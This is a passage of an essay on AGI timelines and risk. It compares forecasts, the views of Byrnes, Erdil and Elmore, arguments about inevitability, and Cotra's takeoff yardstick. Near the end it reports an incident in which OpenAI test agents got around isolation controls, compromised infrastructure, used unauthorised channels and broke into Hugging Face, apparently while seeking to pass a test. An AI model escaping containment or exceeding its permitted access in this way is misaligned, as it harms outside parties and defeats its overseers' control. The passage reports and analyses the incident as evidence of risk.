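B's total is less than half of A's, but the dates explain only part of the difference. If late arrival were as dangerous as early arrival, at 10%, A's total would be 9% and B's would be 7%. That gap would come entirely from the chance that nobody builds AGI this century, which B puts at 30% and A at 10%, and not from delay.

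The table shows what happens when the 4% changes and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives between 2040 and 2100 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| 15% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 13.0% |

If B would dismiss any total risk below 1%, even a zero chance of catastrophe after late arrival would not be low enough, because the small chance of early arrival contributes 1% by itself. If B would dismiss anything below 2%, the chance of catastrophe after late arrival has to be under about 1.7%. If B rules out arrival before 2040 altogether and wants a total below 0.1%, catastrophe must follow fewer than one in 600 late arrivals. B may have reasons to think late AGI is that safe, but a forecast of when it arrives isn't one of them.

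The same calculation helps to interpret very low estimates. One of Chappell's critics guessed that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. A person with roughly B's dates could reach that number only by thinking that early AGI has about a one-in-a-million chance of wiping people out. (The critic still favoured some investigation and some precautions, just not urgent ones.)

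### Why AGI might be late

The argument now depends on b, the danger if AGI arrives late. People who doubt that AGI is close disagree about b, largely because they doubt it for different reasons.

Byrnes describes himself as an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who thinks large language models will never become transformative AI. In a June 2026 update, he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He thinks these models may keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter a great deal. He compared them to the chess engine Stockfish, since each new version easily beats the one before it but none is going to take over the world.

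Byrnes complains that people constantly treat this view as a refutation of AI risk. His example is Venkatesh Rao, who argued for 7,000 words that a language model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, although an AI with a robot body could be. Byrnes replies that if this is right, people will obviously build AIs with robot bodies sooner or later, and we should discuss whether those would be dangerous.

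He doesn't claim that transformative AI is far away, either. The field changes so much in 10 or 20 years that researchers could invent, refine and scale up techniques that don't yet exist. He thought a plateau-ist in 2023 could feel confident about 2023 and fairly confident about 2024, but should be increasingly unsure after that. Even if we knew transformative AI was many decades off, he would want people "working frantically right now" on alignment.

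Byrnes doubts that language models can become transformative AI, and he wrote that he would probably be slightly less concerned about AI risk if he believed they could. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer wondered whether to become more optimistic, since Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while still being friendly and accepting correction. Byrnes's probability of doom was still high, and he expected "brain-like AGI", a next generation of AI that differs in kind from the current one. If he is right about that, the good behaviour of current systems is weak evidence about how AGI will behave.

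He has become less sure that language models won't become powerful enough to seize control from humanity. In the comments under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he allowed that they might do so even if they fall short of the most powerful possible AI. He thought this wouldn't happen, but he wasn't confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for it.

Another alignment researcher gives much later dates and is at least as pessimistic. This researcher thinks AGI probably requires several significant new ideas about intelligence, which have to come one after another, so adding people hardly speeds up the process. The researcher's estimates, offered as little more than guesses, are a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40–45% over the following 45 years or so, and a median of about 2075.

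The same researcher says that nobody has a good reason to think any current idea would make AGI safe, and that everyone will die if AGI arrives within five years. If early arrival makes catastrophe nearly certain, a 3–10% chance of early arrival adds 3 to 10 percentage points of risk, about as much as forecaster A's total. The decades before 2075 help only if people use them well. One of the researcher's main hopes is to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could solve alignment later.

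### Erdil's multi-decade case

Ege Erdil, whose median date for the automation of remote work is 2045, has different reasons for expecting a late date, and the first is economic. He estimates that AI able to do all remote work would be worth about $20 trillion a year. In the spring of 2025 he calculated that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent exponential rate. He expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but whose growth rate fell by a factor of ten after 2000.

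He also doubts that AI will suddenly speed up its own development by improving its software. Research is messier than writing code, and experiments need computing power and data as well as ideas. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for several months during the following decade without a large increase in computing power.

His remaining reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Erdil and Barnett gave an example in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation recorded while both worked at Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude had been trained on many guides to the game *Pokémon Red* and could probably have told a stuck player what to do, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Erdil thought that most jobs depend on this sort of practical competence, and that AI was improving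 at it much more slowly than at mathematics.

His timelines have shortened, though. In that conversation he estimated that AI capable of any remote job was about 30 years away, down from 40 in late 2023, and in his essay from the same spring he estimated 20. He changed his mind mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted. He still expected growth to slow, and he noted in the essay that Nvidia's quarterly reports already showed falling growth rates.

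Erdil reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Byrnes. He and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They want this to happen as fast as possible because of the wealth and new products it would bring. They accept that AI needs safety research and expect that research to succeed. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett also questioned the assumption that AI must lead to either utopia or extinction.

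Erdil is calm about AGI for much the same reason that he expects it to be late. He thinks AI will need enormous amounts of hardware and will spread through the economy job by job, so a superintelligence will not suddenly appear in a single data centre. His 2045 date explains little of his calm, because he is trying to bring AGI forward and would hardly do so if he thought it was as dangerous as Byrnes does. Byrnes believes that current designs are inadequate, which in his view makes AGI both harder to date and more frightening. The risk from late AGI therefore depends a great deal on whether it is late because automation is gradual or because researchers still lack a crucial idea.

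### What the extra years would change

If AGI arrives late, there is more time for safety research. Byrnes would much rather transformative AI came later than sooner, because he thinks people are making "slow but steady progress" on getting ready. When a reader asked how he knew, he mentioned his own work and some recent concepts he found useful, such as goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. He also had the impression that younger AI researchers were less likely than older ones to mock the subject. This is one researcher's view of his own field, and he admitted that it might not convince a sceptic.

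Research also has to apply to the AI that people eventually build. Byrnes noted in 2023 that much of the alignment discussion was about the peculiarities of language models, and he thought it far from obvious that this discussion would stay relevant if the design changed. Thirty years of work on the wrong design might barely reduce b.

Institutions can learn too, and Erdil puts more faith in that than in research done far in advance. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that plans people make today will be obsolete when the events occur, because everyone will have learned so much by then. He would prefer better institutions and the flexibility to respond. His example was British planning before the Second World War. The government expected hundreds of thousands of casualties from bombing in the first two or three weeks, but Britain suffered fewer than that in the whole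 six years. The planners hadn't foreseen how inaccurate bombing at night would be, or how well firefighters would cope.

Patel objected that bombing did become devastating, and that one night of firebombing in Tokyo killed 84,000 people. Erdil replied that this had taken years, and that the original forecast was still wrong by roughly a factor of a hundred. The example supports both of them, because the planners were badly wrong about the first weeks of the war but right that aircraft could destroy cities. People who concluded from the quiet early months that bombing was harmless would also have been wrong.

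Late arrival could also be more dangerous because more hardware will exist by then. Erdil estimated that Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2024, equivalent to 4 million human brains at his figure of 10¹⁵ per brain. If the price of computing keeps falling as it has, in 20 years even the 2024 level of spending, about $100 billion a year, would buy roughly 10²⁴ operations per second, equivalent to a billion brains.

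Growth in computing hardware matters less in Erdil's scenario, because AI grows along with it and people have time to adjust. But Byrnes thinks that with better algorithms, transformative AI might need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and possibly far less. If researchers found those algorithms in 2045, the world's chips could run about 250 times as many copies as they could have in 2024, and many more companies and governments could afford to try building it. The discovery would also be more of a shock after decades in which AI had seemed manageable, with known limits.

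International politics could make late AGI more or less dangerous. Extra decades might give governments time to agree on limits and learn how to enforce them. They might also let more rival states reach the frontier while relations between them get worse. The researcher whose median estimate for AGI is 2075 says it might take a very long time because it is very hard to build, because civilisation collapses, or because people coordinate for a long time not to build it. The researcher thinks such coordination is quite unlikely. A society rebuilding after a collapse would presumably be a worse place to develop AGI than one with decades of practice at restraint.

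Forecaster B's 4% could be a weighted average over cases like these. Suppose 20 of B's 60 percentage points for late arrival are for gradual automation, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, 30 are for an unfamiliar design, with a 5% chance, and 10 are for a world in which war or hostility has weakened the institutions that ought to be in charge, with a 7% chance. The average is then 4%. If B learned that automation would not be gradual, it would rise to 5.5%, even if the expected dates did not change.

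Byrnes is one of the people most worried about what comes after language models, and he still prefers that AGI arrive later, which suggests that time helps on balance. But he is comparing the same technology with more or less time to prepare for it. A forecaster who moves from A's dates to B's has usually also learned something about the technology, and what they learned may be bad news. Nobody has measured b, and the arguments on either side are too speculative to show that it is close to zero.

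### Whether AI still comes first

Chappell addresses only people who say AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. Effective altruists, who try to find out where money and work do the most good, ask the harder question of whether AI safety deserves resources ahead of everything else. Some of them argued about this in 2024 after Patel interviewed François Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks language models won't lead to AGI.

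Byrnes agreed with Chollet but still thought safety work was overwhelmingly valuable. He told an allegory in which an intelligent alien species is on its way to Earth. A sceptic replied that nobody can see any aliens. If astronomers pointed a telescope where they were told to and found meteors, the sceptic would be very upset if the movement kept paying for an anti-alien space laser instead of malaria bed nets. The sceptic said that people and animals need help now, and didn't think AI should count as the world's most pressing problem without the urgency and certainty.

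Another participant asked whether the sceptic put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 10%. This participant found it hard to name a greater threat to humanity's survival than AI, even on quite long timelines. The strongest candidate was biological risk, followed perhaps by nuclear war, depending on how likely civilisation would be to recover from it. But the participant conceded that on longer timelines, technical alignment research might look weak compared with other ways of making AI go well.

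The sceptic declined to give a probability and doubted it made sense to use one for something so uncertain. Most of the arguments the sceptic had seen relied either on other people's numbers or on extending straight lines on graphs. The sceptic added that the claim that AI safety is overwhelmingly important rests on contested philosophical beliefs about value and what the future would be like.

Anyone who pays for bed nets instead of safety research is acting as if the risk were small enough, or hard enough to reduce, to justify that choice, even if they decline to name a probability. Byrnes made a related point in another exchange, with someone who argued that progress could stall for 30 years and that nothing guaranteed otherwise. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold".

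The sceptic is right, however, that a forecast can't settle how causes rank. In the illustration, replacing A's beliefs with B's divides the risk by about 2.3. If the work is equally effective either way, that changes the top cause only if another cause was already within a factor of 2.3 of AI. But the work's effectiveness may depend on the date much more strongly than the risk does, through what is called leverage.

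Fergusq's case against giving AI priority relies even less on dates. Effective altruists commonly judge a cause by how important, neglected and tractable it is, with tractability meaning how much extra effort would achieve. Fergusq thinks AI risk fails all three tests. It isn't neglected, in Fergusq's view, because large companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, and nobody can study how to make AGI safe because AGI doesn't exist. Fergusq says both points would stand even if AGI had a 1% chance of arriving in the next decade. The claim about neglect would be just as strong if AGI were five years away. Ng and Hanson also made the claim about tractability, which gets weaker if AGI turns out to resemble systems researchers can already study.

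People can take the risk seriously without ranking it first. Mathers, who defended Chappell's 1%, gives his own money to animal welfare. He thinks society should spend something on the possibility of AGI within ten years. But he doesn't know how much effective altruists should spend on it, because they are looking for the single best use of their money, and many worthwhile things fail that test.

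The ranking also depends on whose lives count. A catastrophe in 2085 would kill few people who are adults today, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a good reason to put malaria ahead of AI if timelines are long. The delay makes very little difference to someone who gives equal weight to people not yet born.

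## What arguing about dates concedes

Suppose a sceptic says that AI risk isn't worth worrying about because AGI is fifty years away, and someone who takes the risk seriously replies that it is more like five. They could then argue only about chip supplies and benchmark scores. If the sceptic wins, both may come away feeling that AI isn't dangerous, although neither has discussed whether AGI would be dangerous in fifty years.

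One complaint about arguing over dates is that it concedes too much to pessimists, which can mean pessimists about AI progress or about its outcome. The first group doubts that researchers will build AGI soon, and answering them with an earlier date seems to accept that a distant AGI would be harmless. The second group expects AGI to end in catastrophe, and telling them when it will arrive treats its arrival as settled and ignores the choice not to build it. A speaker can avoid one of these concessions and still make the other.

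### What the sceptic gets for free

The sceptic's conclusion needs two premises, that AGI is far away and that an AGI so far away needs no attention now. Disputing the first doesn't commit anyone to the second, just as a lawyer who shows that her client was in Paris on the night of a burglary hasn't admitted that he would be guilty if he had been at home. But someone who defends concern about AI only by forecasting AGI for 2030 has no argument left if the listener finds the forecast weak, or if 2030 passes without AGI. They could also have argued, without settling the date, that preparation takes decades or that late AGI might be as dangerous as early AGI.

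Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has made a similar complaint, though she doesn't call it a concession. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was "too high and too close", and that it was time to work on solutions. Her solution is to pause development of the most advanced models indefinitely, until it is safe to continue. She thinks most new forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan that depends on every small change in them is probably too fragile. She also sees people treat the median date as a deadline, giving up a project that might have its greatest effect in 2029 and spending months looking for a faster one, which usually turns out to be worse.

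In the discussion under the post, she objected to using dates for persuasion. She wrote that forecasts create panic and are "an invitation to quibble with the forecasts" when people should be facing the evidence of danger. She would rather convince people that AI development is dangerous and that anyone doing it must be very cautious. A reader compared this to tobacco and climate change, where opponents of regulation used uncertainty to justify delay. The reader thought people use timelines as another excuse, saying that AGI might not come for five or even ten years.

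Elmore's argument depends on dates more than it seems to. "Too close" is a claim about time, and she also wrote that, in her opinion, AI was "basically already there" on AGI. Someone who believes that has little need for a forecast, but a sceptic who expects AGI in fifty years would reject "too close". Elmore would then have to defend a short timeline or explain why the risk is too high even on a long one.

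### A lifetime instead of a year

One way to avoid arguing about precise dates is to ask only whether superintelligence will arrive in the listener's lifetime. In November 2025 a blogger argued that it makes no difference whether it comes in 5 years or 20, because even if progress stalled for a decade and then resumed, the superintelligence people eventually built would still be a threat. The blogger was unsure whether to expect it in 2, 20 or 40 years, but thought people would almost certainly be able to build it before 2080. The blogger's other two premises were that nobody knows how to make something smarter than people without endangering humanity, and that researchers can start making progress on this problem today.

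The blogger put it this way because laypeople tend not to believe "AGI in X years", since most values of X sound short. When the blogger instead told them that computers are only decades old and that, at this rate, AGI will almost certainly come in their lifetime, they agreed that AI safety was worth worrying about. This is one person's report of some conversations, but it is plausible.

"Within your lifetime" is still a forecast, though a much safer one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who are among the more cautious forecasters, in effect give AGI about a 60% chance of arriving by 2065 (75% of 80%), when a 30-year-old today can reasonably expect to be alive. But the deadline depends on the reader's age. Someone aged 75 may not live much past 2040, and the same experts give AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The argument is weakest for older people, including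 many who run governments, unless they are also thinking of their grandchildren. The blogger allowed for this in a note that extended the argument to the lifetimes of people the reader cares about, possibly including all future humans. The reader's age then no longer matters, but the reader has to care about the distant future, which the original argument didn't require.

Readers thought "almost certain" was too strong, since a 20-year-old woman has roughly a 9% chance of dying before 60 and a 20-year-old man roughly 15%. They also pointed out that more than a million people die every week, so delaying a technology that might cure disease could lead to more deaths. Others accepted the argument as a reason to care about AI, but thought dates mattered a lot once someone had decided to work on it, because the best kind of work depends on how much time is left. The blogger agreed and called the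 argument a first approximation.

### Whether a 10% chance is enough

Another approach is to choose a claim so weak that few people will dispute it. Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, argued that further work on timelines had diminishing returns. A commenter on the post thought it was still useful to know whether the chance of AGI by 2100 is 1% or more than 10%, but much less useful to know whether the chance by 2050 is one third or two thirds.

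According to the commenter, a 10% chance of AGI by 2100 is enough for someone who estimates it to put alignment at or near the top of their priorities, if they also think that AGI would be an enormous event and that aligning the first systems looks hard. Reaching 10% takes very little evidence. To go lower, a person must be more than 90% sure that neither deep learning, the method behind today's AI, nor anything that comes after it will produce AGI this century.

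Someone defending the case for AI risk can accept a sceptic's estimate that AGI is fifty years away and ask what happens when it arrives. This is a good reply because the sceptic has already granted far more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2100.

The significance of a 10% chance of AGI this century depends on how dangerous AGI would be. If its arrival had a 4% chance of leading to catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration for late AGI, the chance of catastrophe this century would be 0.4%, or one in 250. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected death toll would be about 32 million.

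Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to calculations like this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They point out that probabilities of AGI are personal judgements, whereas the probabilities in a coin toss come from repeated trials. They add that multiplying even a 1% chance by a large enough number of future people can make every present concern look trivial. This is a fair objection to using the product to rank AI above everything else, but a weaker objection to the modest claim that a one-in-250 chance of such a disaster deserves some attention.

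Knowing that there is a 10% chance by 2100 also isn't enough to decide when to start preparing. If the whole 10% fell in the 2090s, people could put off a 15-year programme of preparation until the 2070s. If it were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the chance would be about 1.3% a decade, and the case for starting now would depend on how long preparation takes.

Chappell's minimal argument partly fills this gap by including a premise that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* also uses few premises, on the grounds that arguments for AI risk often rely on far too many unstated assumptions. If the real dangers look different from the ones in the argument, people may give them less attention. A date for AGI is one such assumption, and a weak claim about it is safer than a strong one.

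A 10% chance of AGI this century may be enough to make someone take AI risk seriously, but not enough to make them work on it. One person who works on AI safety said they would probably not do so if the chance of AGI within 50 years were below 30%, and thought many of their colleagues felt the same. Spreading 10% evenly over the rest of the century puts only about 7% in the next 50 years. This person expects some radical change over the next hundred years in any case, and wants to work on whichever change will matter first.

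### Why the date matters so much to listeners

Many people won't discuss the danger of AGI until they have settled when it will arrive. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* argues that people usually barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. It describes conversations in which someone starts by saying that AGI wouldn't kill humans, then gradually reveals that they think so mainly because they don't expect real AGI in their lifetime, so arguing with them about the danger is pointless. The essay recommends saying that many people with the most relevant expertise expect AGI fairly soon and others expect it later, so it might well be soon.

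If this is right, talking about dates addresses what the sceptic really doubts. The essay's only evidence is its author's impression of conversations, but other people report the same thing. One commenter on a different post thought people had studied timelines so heavily because many of them decide whether to work on AI safety based on the answer. The commenter had found that careful models showing AGI could come soon were a good way to convince them.

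Some of Elmore's readers also defended forecasts as a means of persuasion. One of them, tlevin, thought forecasts with an empirical basis had already drawn attention to AI risk from people in government who would otherwise have been focused on other things. But titotal, the critic who found the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's report, warned that investors who were convinced that AGI is near, but not that it is dangerous, might rush to invest and bring it closer.

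Ben West, the corresponding author of a paper he suspected Elmore had in mind, said he had worried about this before publication. Afterwards, the venture capitalists he heard from seemed to want to invest in start-ups that build products on existing models, and he noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price. In his experience, getting people to take short timelines seriously was very close to getting them to care about AI risk. He acknowledged that the people who contacted him were probably not typical.

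Ordinary discounting of the future doesn't explain why a later date makes people lose interest altogether. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm 20 years away counts for about 38% as much as one today. A harm 50 years away counts for about 9%, which is still a huge loss if the harm is a disaster that kills everyone. The rate would have to be about 12% for a harm 20 years away to count for only a tenth as much. One reader of the essay suggested that people ignore what may happen in twenty years because they can't see how to affect it now. In that case, telling people what they can do may help more than giving an earlier date, and Elmore thinks many messages about AI safety leave this out.

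The defender in the opening example could also argue both that the sceptic may be too sure of fifty years and that AGI in fifty years could still be dangerous. Starting with "suppose you're right about the date" has the advantage of showing whether the sceptic doubts the danger at all.

### Leaving out the choice not to build it

AGI will arrive only if people keep building it, but the question "When will AGI arrive?" makes its arrival sound independent of what people do. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues that people who forget this make bad decisions. Almost anything will happen eventually, so the essay replaces "inevitable", which sets no time limit, with "n-inevitable", meaning bound to happen within n years. It then denies that AGI is inevitable within 5 years or that superintelligence is inevitable within 10.

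The reason it gives is that so few people could build them. By its count there are only two leading companies, both in the same city. They have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars for each small advance and have little political power to resist regulation. The spread of nuclear weapons once looked much harder to prevent, since Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them.

This argument is stronger over the next decade than over the rest of the century. If Byrnes is right that improved algorithms might one day produce transformative AI with no more computing power than GPT-4 used, governments would eventually have to restrain far more than a few companies. Whether people can decide not to build AGI may therefore depend on how long they have to keep to that decision.

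*On Inevitability* complains that a typical AI safety organisation says on its website that superhuman AI will exist within a few years and that the organisation's job is to make sure this goes well. Nobody there disputes that it will exist or tries to stop it. The essay uses mass unemployment to illustrate the harm this does. If AI outperformed people at every job, governments could tax the AI economy and pay everyone an income, but they would no longer need people's work and might eventually stop paying. People who think superintelligence is inevitable look for laws and institutions to prevent that. The essay predicts that these will fail and argues that the simple solution, not building superintelligence, never occurs to these people.

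Its account of the field is too sweeping, though the belief it attacks is common. Elmore's group exists to campaign for a pause, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead. But *Human-level AI is not inevitable* describes "AGI is inevitable" as perhaps the most common reply to the question of whether we should build a technology that may kill us all. The argument is that AGI is so useful that someone will build it, and that if the present companies don't, someone less responsible will. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* answers with cases in which people collectively held back from deploying a dangerous technology, though it admits that the comparisons are imperfect.

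Chappell's claim that superintelligence is "just a matter of time" allows for deliberate efforts to prevent it, though it could sound like the same belief. His full claim is that we shouldn't *by default* expect social and political barriers to prevent it *automatically*, which is a prediction about what happens if nobody makes such an effort.

### Who benefits from an arrival date

Loi and colleagues describe how a forecast can become a constraint on policy. People start with the speculative claim that AGI may exist some day, with some probability. They then take its existence as given and fit every other decision around it, although AGI is an outcome that policy could promote or avoid. They debate how to align superintelligence and stop asking what kinds of AI they want.

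The paper argues that this suits AI companies. If superintelligence stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. The long-term risk costs them nothing in the near term, and funding safety research makes them look responsible.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines the dates that company leaders have predicted. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean promises about a future so remote and vague that nobody can check them, which sustain excitement and investment longer than ordinary hype does. Its examples include two predictions. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters treat AGI as near when they want investment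 and light regulation, and as distant when someone might hold them to a promise.

He also says that changes in these dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. That is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. Commercial motives also can't fully explain shorter timelines, because groups with nothing to sell have shortened theirs too.

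The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. The institute says warnings of existential risk often have the same effect, because they make flawed systems seem all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China.

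It cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, worried about Japanese competition, spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed even by its own standards. It also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The AI Now Institute and Belsunces Gonçalves reject inevitability partly because they doubt that companies can build AGI with what they now have. *On Inevitability* also rejects it, but assumes that companies could well succeed unless someone stops them. Evidence of rapid progress weakens the doubts about feasibility but makes the case for stopping more urgent. A forecast that helps a company raise money may also be correct, since some people would profit from predicting AGI within a few years even if it were that close.

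### Treating the date as a choice

A forecast doesn't have to imply that AGI is inevitable, provided the forecaster states what they assume people will do in the meantime. The forecaster can replace a single distribution F(t) with two, one for a world in which nobody slows AI down and another for a world in which governments do. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are of the first kind, because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In July 2026 the group published a scenario of the second kind, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

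According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan includes an international deal and a verified slowdown, with AI companies open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, said that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year. But Axios reported that the group thinks people can only slow superintelligence, not prevent it. So in *AI 2040*, people choose when superintelligence arrives but not whether it does. *On Inevitability* objects to this, citing the scenario's ending, in which humans solve alignment and let AIs run the world for their benefit.

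Someone who treats the date as a choice may also want an early one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom would otherwise eventually die. In many of the models, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best strategy often involves moving quickly. Counting future generations would make a catastrophe much worse and could reverse the result.

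People who want a pause still have some use for forecasts. A reader raised with Elmore the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of agreement when it matters most, when AI is improving very fast. Elmore thought trying to time the push was overcomplicated. She replied that people need to hear about a pause well in advance, so that when a frightening incident happens they already have the idea that a pause could prevent such things. Another reader said that a campaigner for a pause would want to know when such an incident was likely, and whether it would come while people could still respond.

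### Evidence that needs no forecast

In July 2026, a year after that exchange, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several models were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. It says they got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and communicated through unauthorised channels.

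CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI concluded the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

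A sceptic who expects AGI in 2080 can accept all of this evidence, which bears directly on the premise that AGI is dangerous unless its developers have solved alignment. In this case the misalignment was real, the developers did not notice it in time, and the system under test did not stay inside the test. Brundage wrote in 2022 that existing AI was alarming enough to make the case for caution without discussing AGI. Citing such evidence also doesn't require treating AGI as inevitable, because the case for a rule about how companies test their current models doesn't depend on what they will build next.

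The incident doesn't show that the models wanted to do harm. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and that OpenAI found no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is only partly reassuring, because the usual argument for AI risk doesn't require malice, only a system that pursues a goal by means its developers didn't want. But cheating on a test doesn't show that an agent would try to take power or resist being switched off. These models were also working on hacking tasks with weakened safeguards, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

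Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months before it. For most of that period, including the weeks of missed warnings, the public depends largely on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose.

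The harm was also a break-in at a company, which is far less serious than the end of humanity. To infer the larger danger from the break-in, a person has to predict that much more capable systems will have similar faults and that nobody will have fixed them by then, but doesn't have to predict a date. If AGI will have a different design from today's systems, as Byrnes expects, the behaviour of today's systems, good or bad, is weak evidence about AGI. Someone who expects companies to reach AGI with current methods in three years can therefore learn more about AGI from the breach than someone who expects a new design in 2060.

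## Why people with the same timelines disagree about risk

Many people who aren't worried about AI risk now expect AGI within ten years, so they must be unworried for some reason other than thinking it is far off. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher known for her forecasts, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she thinks the disagreement is still mostly about timelines, specifically how long AI will take to transform the world once AGI exists. She suspects that many unworried people expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff afterward.

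### Cotra's yardstick

Takeoff speed traditionally means the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms imprecise, so she looks at progress in physical technology instead. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved processes over the past 20 years, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year will bring after that.

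If m is how many times faster physical technology advances because of AI, then m = 1 means AI has made no difference to the pace. People who expect a fast takeoff think that once AI can do all AI research, it will improve itself until, within months, it is far beyond human ability. Physical technology would hardly change during those months, because the improvement would be in software, so m would stay low. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the AI would create technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, and m would jump into the hundreds or beyond.

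A slow takeoff also involves AI improving AI, but the process speeds up only when AI can also do the physical work of producing AI, which presumably includes making chips and building data centres. The rise in m would be more gradual, and people would see physical changes before AI had fully automated science. The world would still become unrecognisable within years.

Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff and think AI will either make research modestly faster or keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. In either case, m stays close to 1.

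The larger m is, the more a lead in AI matters. If m is constant, a country six months ahead in AI is m/2 years ahead in technology, which is nine months if m is 1.5 and 200 years if m is 400. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else. The table gives her answers for a fast takeoff, and answers based on the same reasoning for the other two cases.

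| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of a six-month lead in AI | Centuries of weapons technology | Small at first, perhaps decisive after a few years | About six months of weapons technology |
| Could misaligned AI kill everyone? | Yes, if it can easily make a plague and then run its own hardware without people | Perhaps within a few years, after visible warning | Only with weapons close to today's, and it would still need people to maintain its hardware |
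| Is slowing AI down worthwhile? | Yes, to gain even a year or two to absorb one century's technology before the next arrives | Yes, though society has some time to adapt anyway | Not for this reason |

The yardstick measures how powerful AI becomes, but not what the AI would do with that power. An aligned AI that delivered a century of progress in a year might cure most diseases. A low m does not rule out catastrophe, since the minimal argument for AI risk described earlier allows for a gradual transition in which people lose control. Takeoff speed can therefore explain a disagreement about extinction only between people who roughly agree about alignment.

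### The same date for different things

According to Cotra, people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to use a weak definition of the term. This makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. Someone might think AI will do most office work in 2027, automate all of science in 2033 and become superintelligent in 2035. This person expects a takeoff of eight years if "AGI" means AI that can do office work, but two years if it means AI that can automate science.

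Someone who hears only "AGI in 2027, superintelligence in 2035" could easily think this forecaster expects a gentle transition. Cotra's thought experiment avoids this problem by using the same demanding threshold for everybody. It also gives everybody the same date, 2028, which she admits is artificial. People who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect AI to take longer to automate science, so some of the apparent disagreement about speed is disagreement about dates.

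### AI as normal technology

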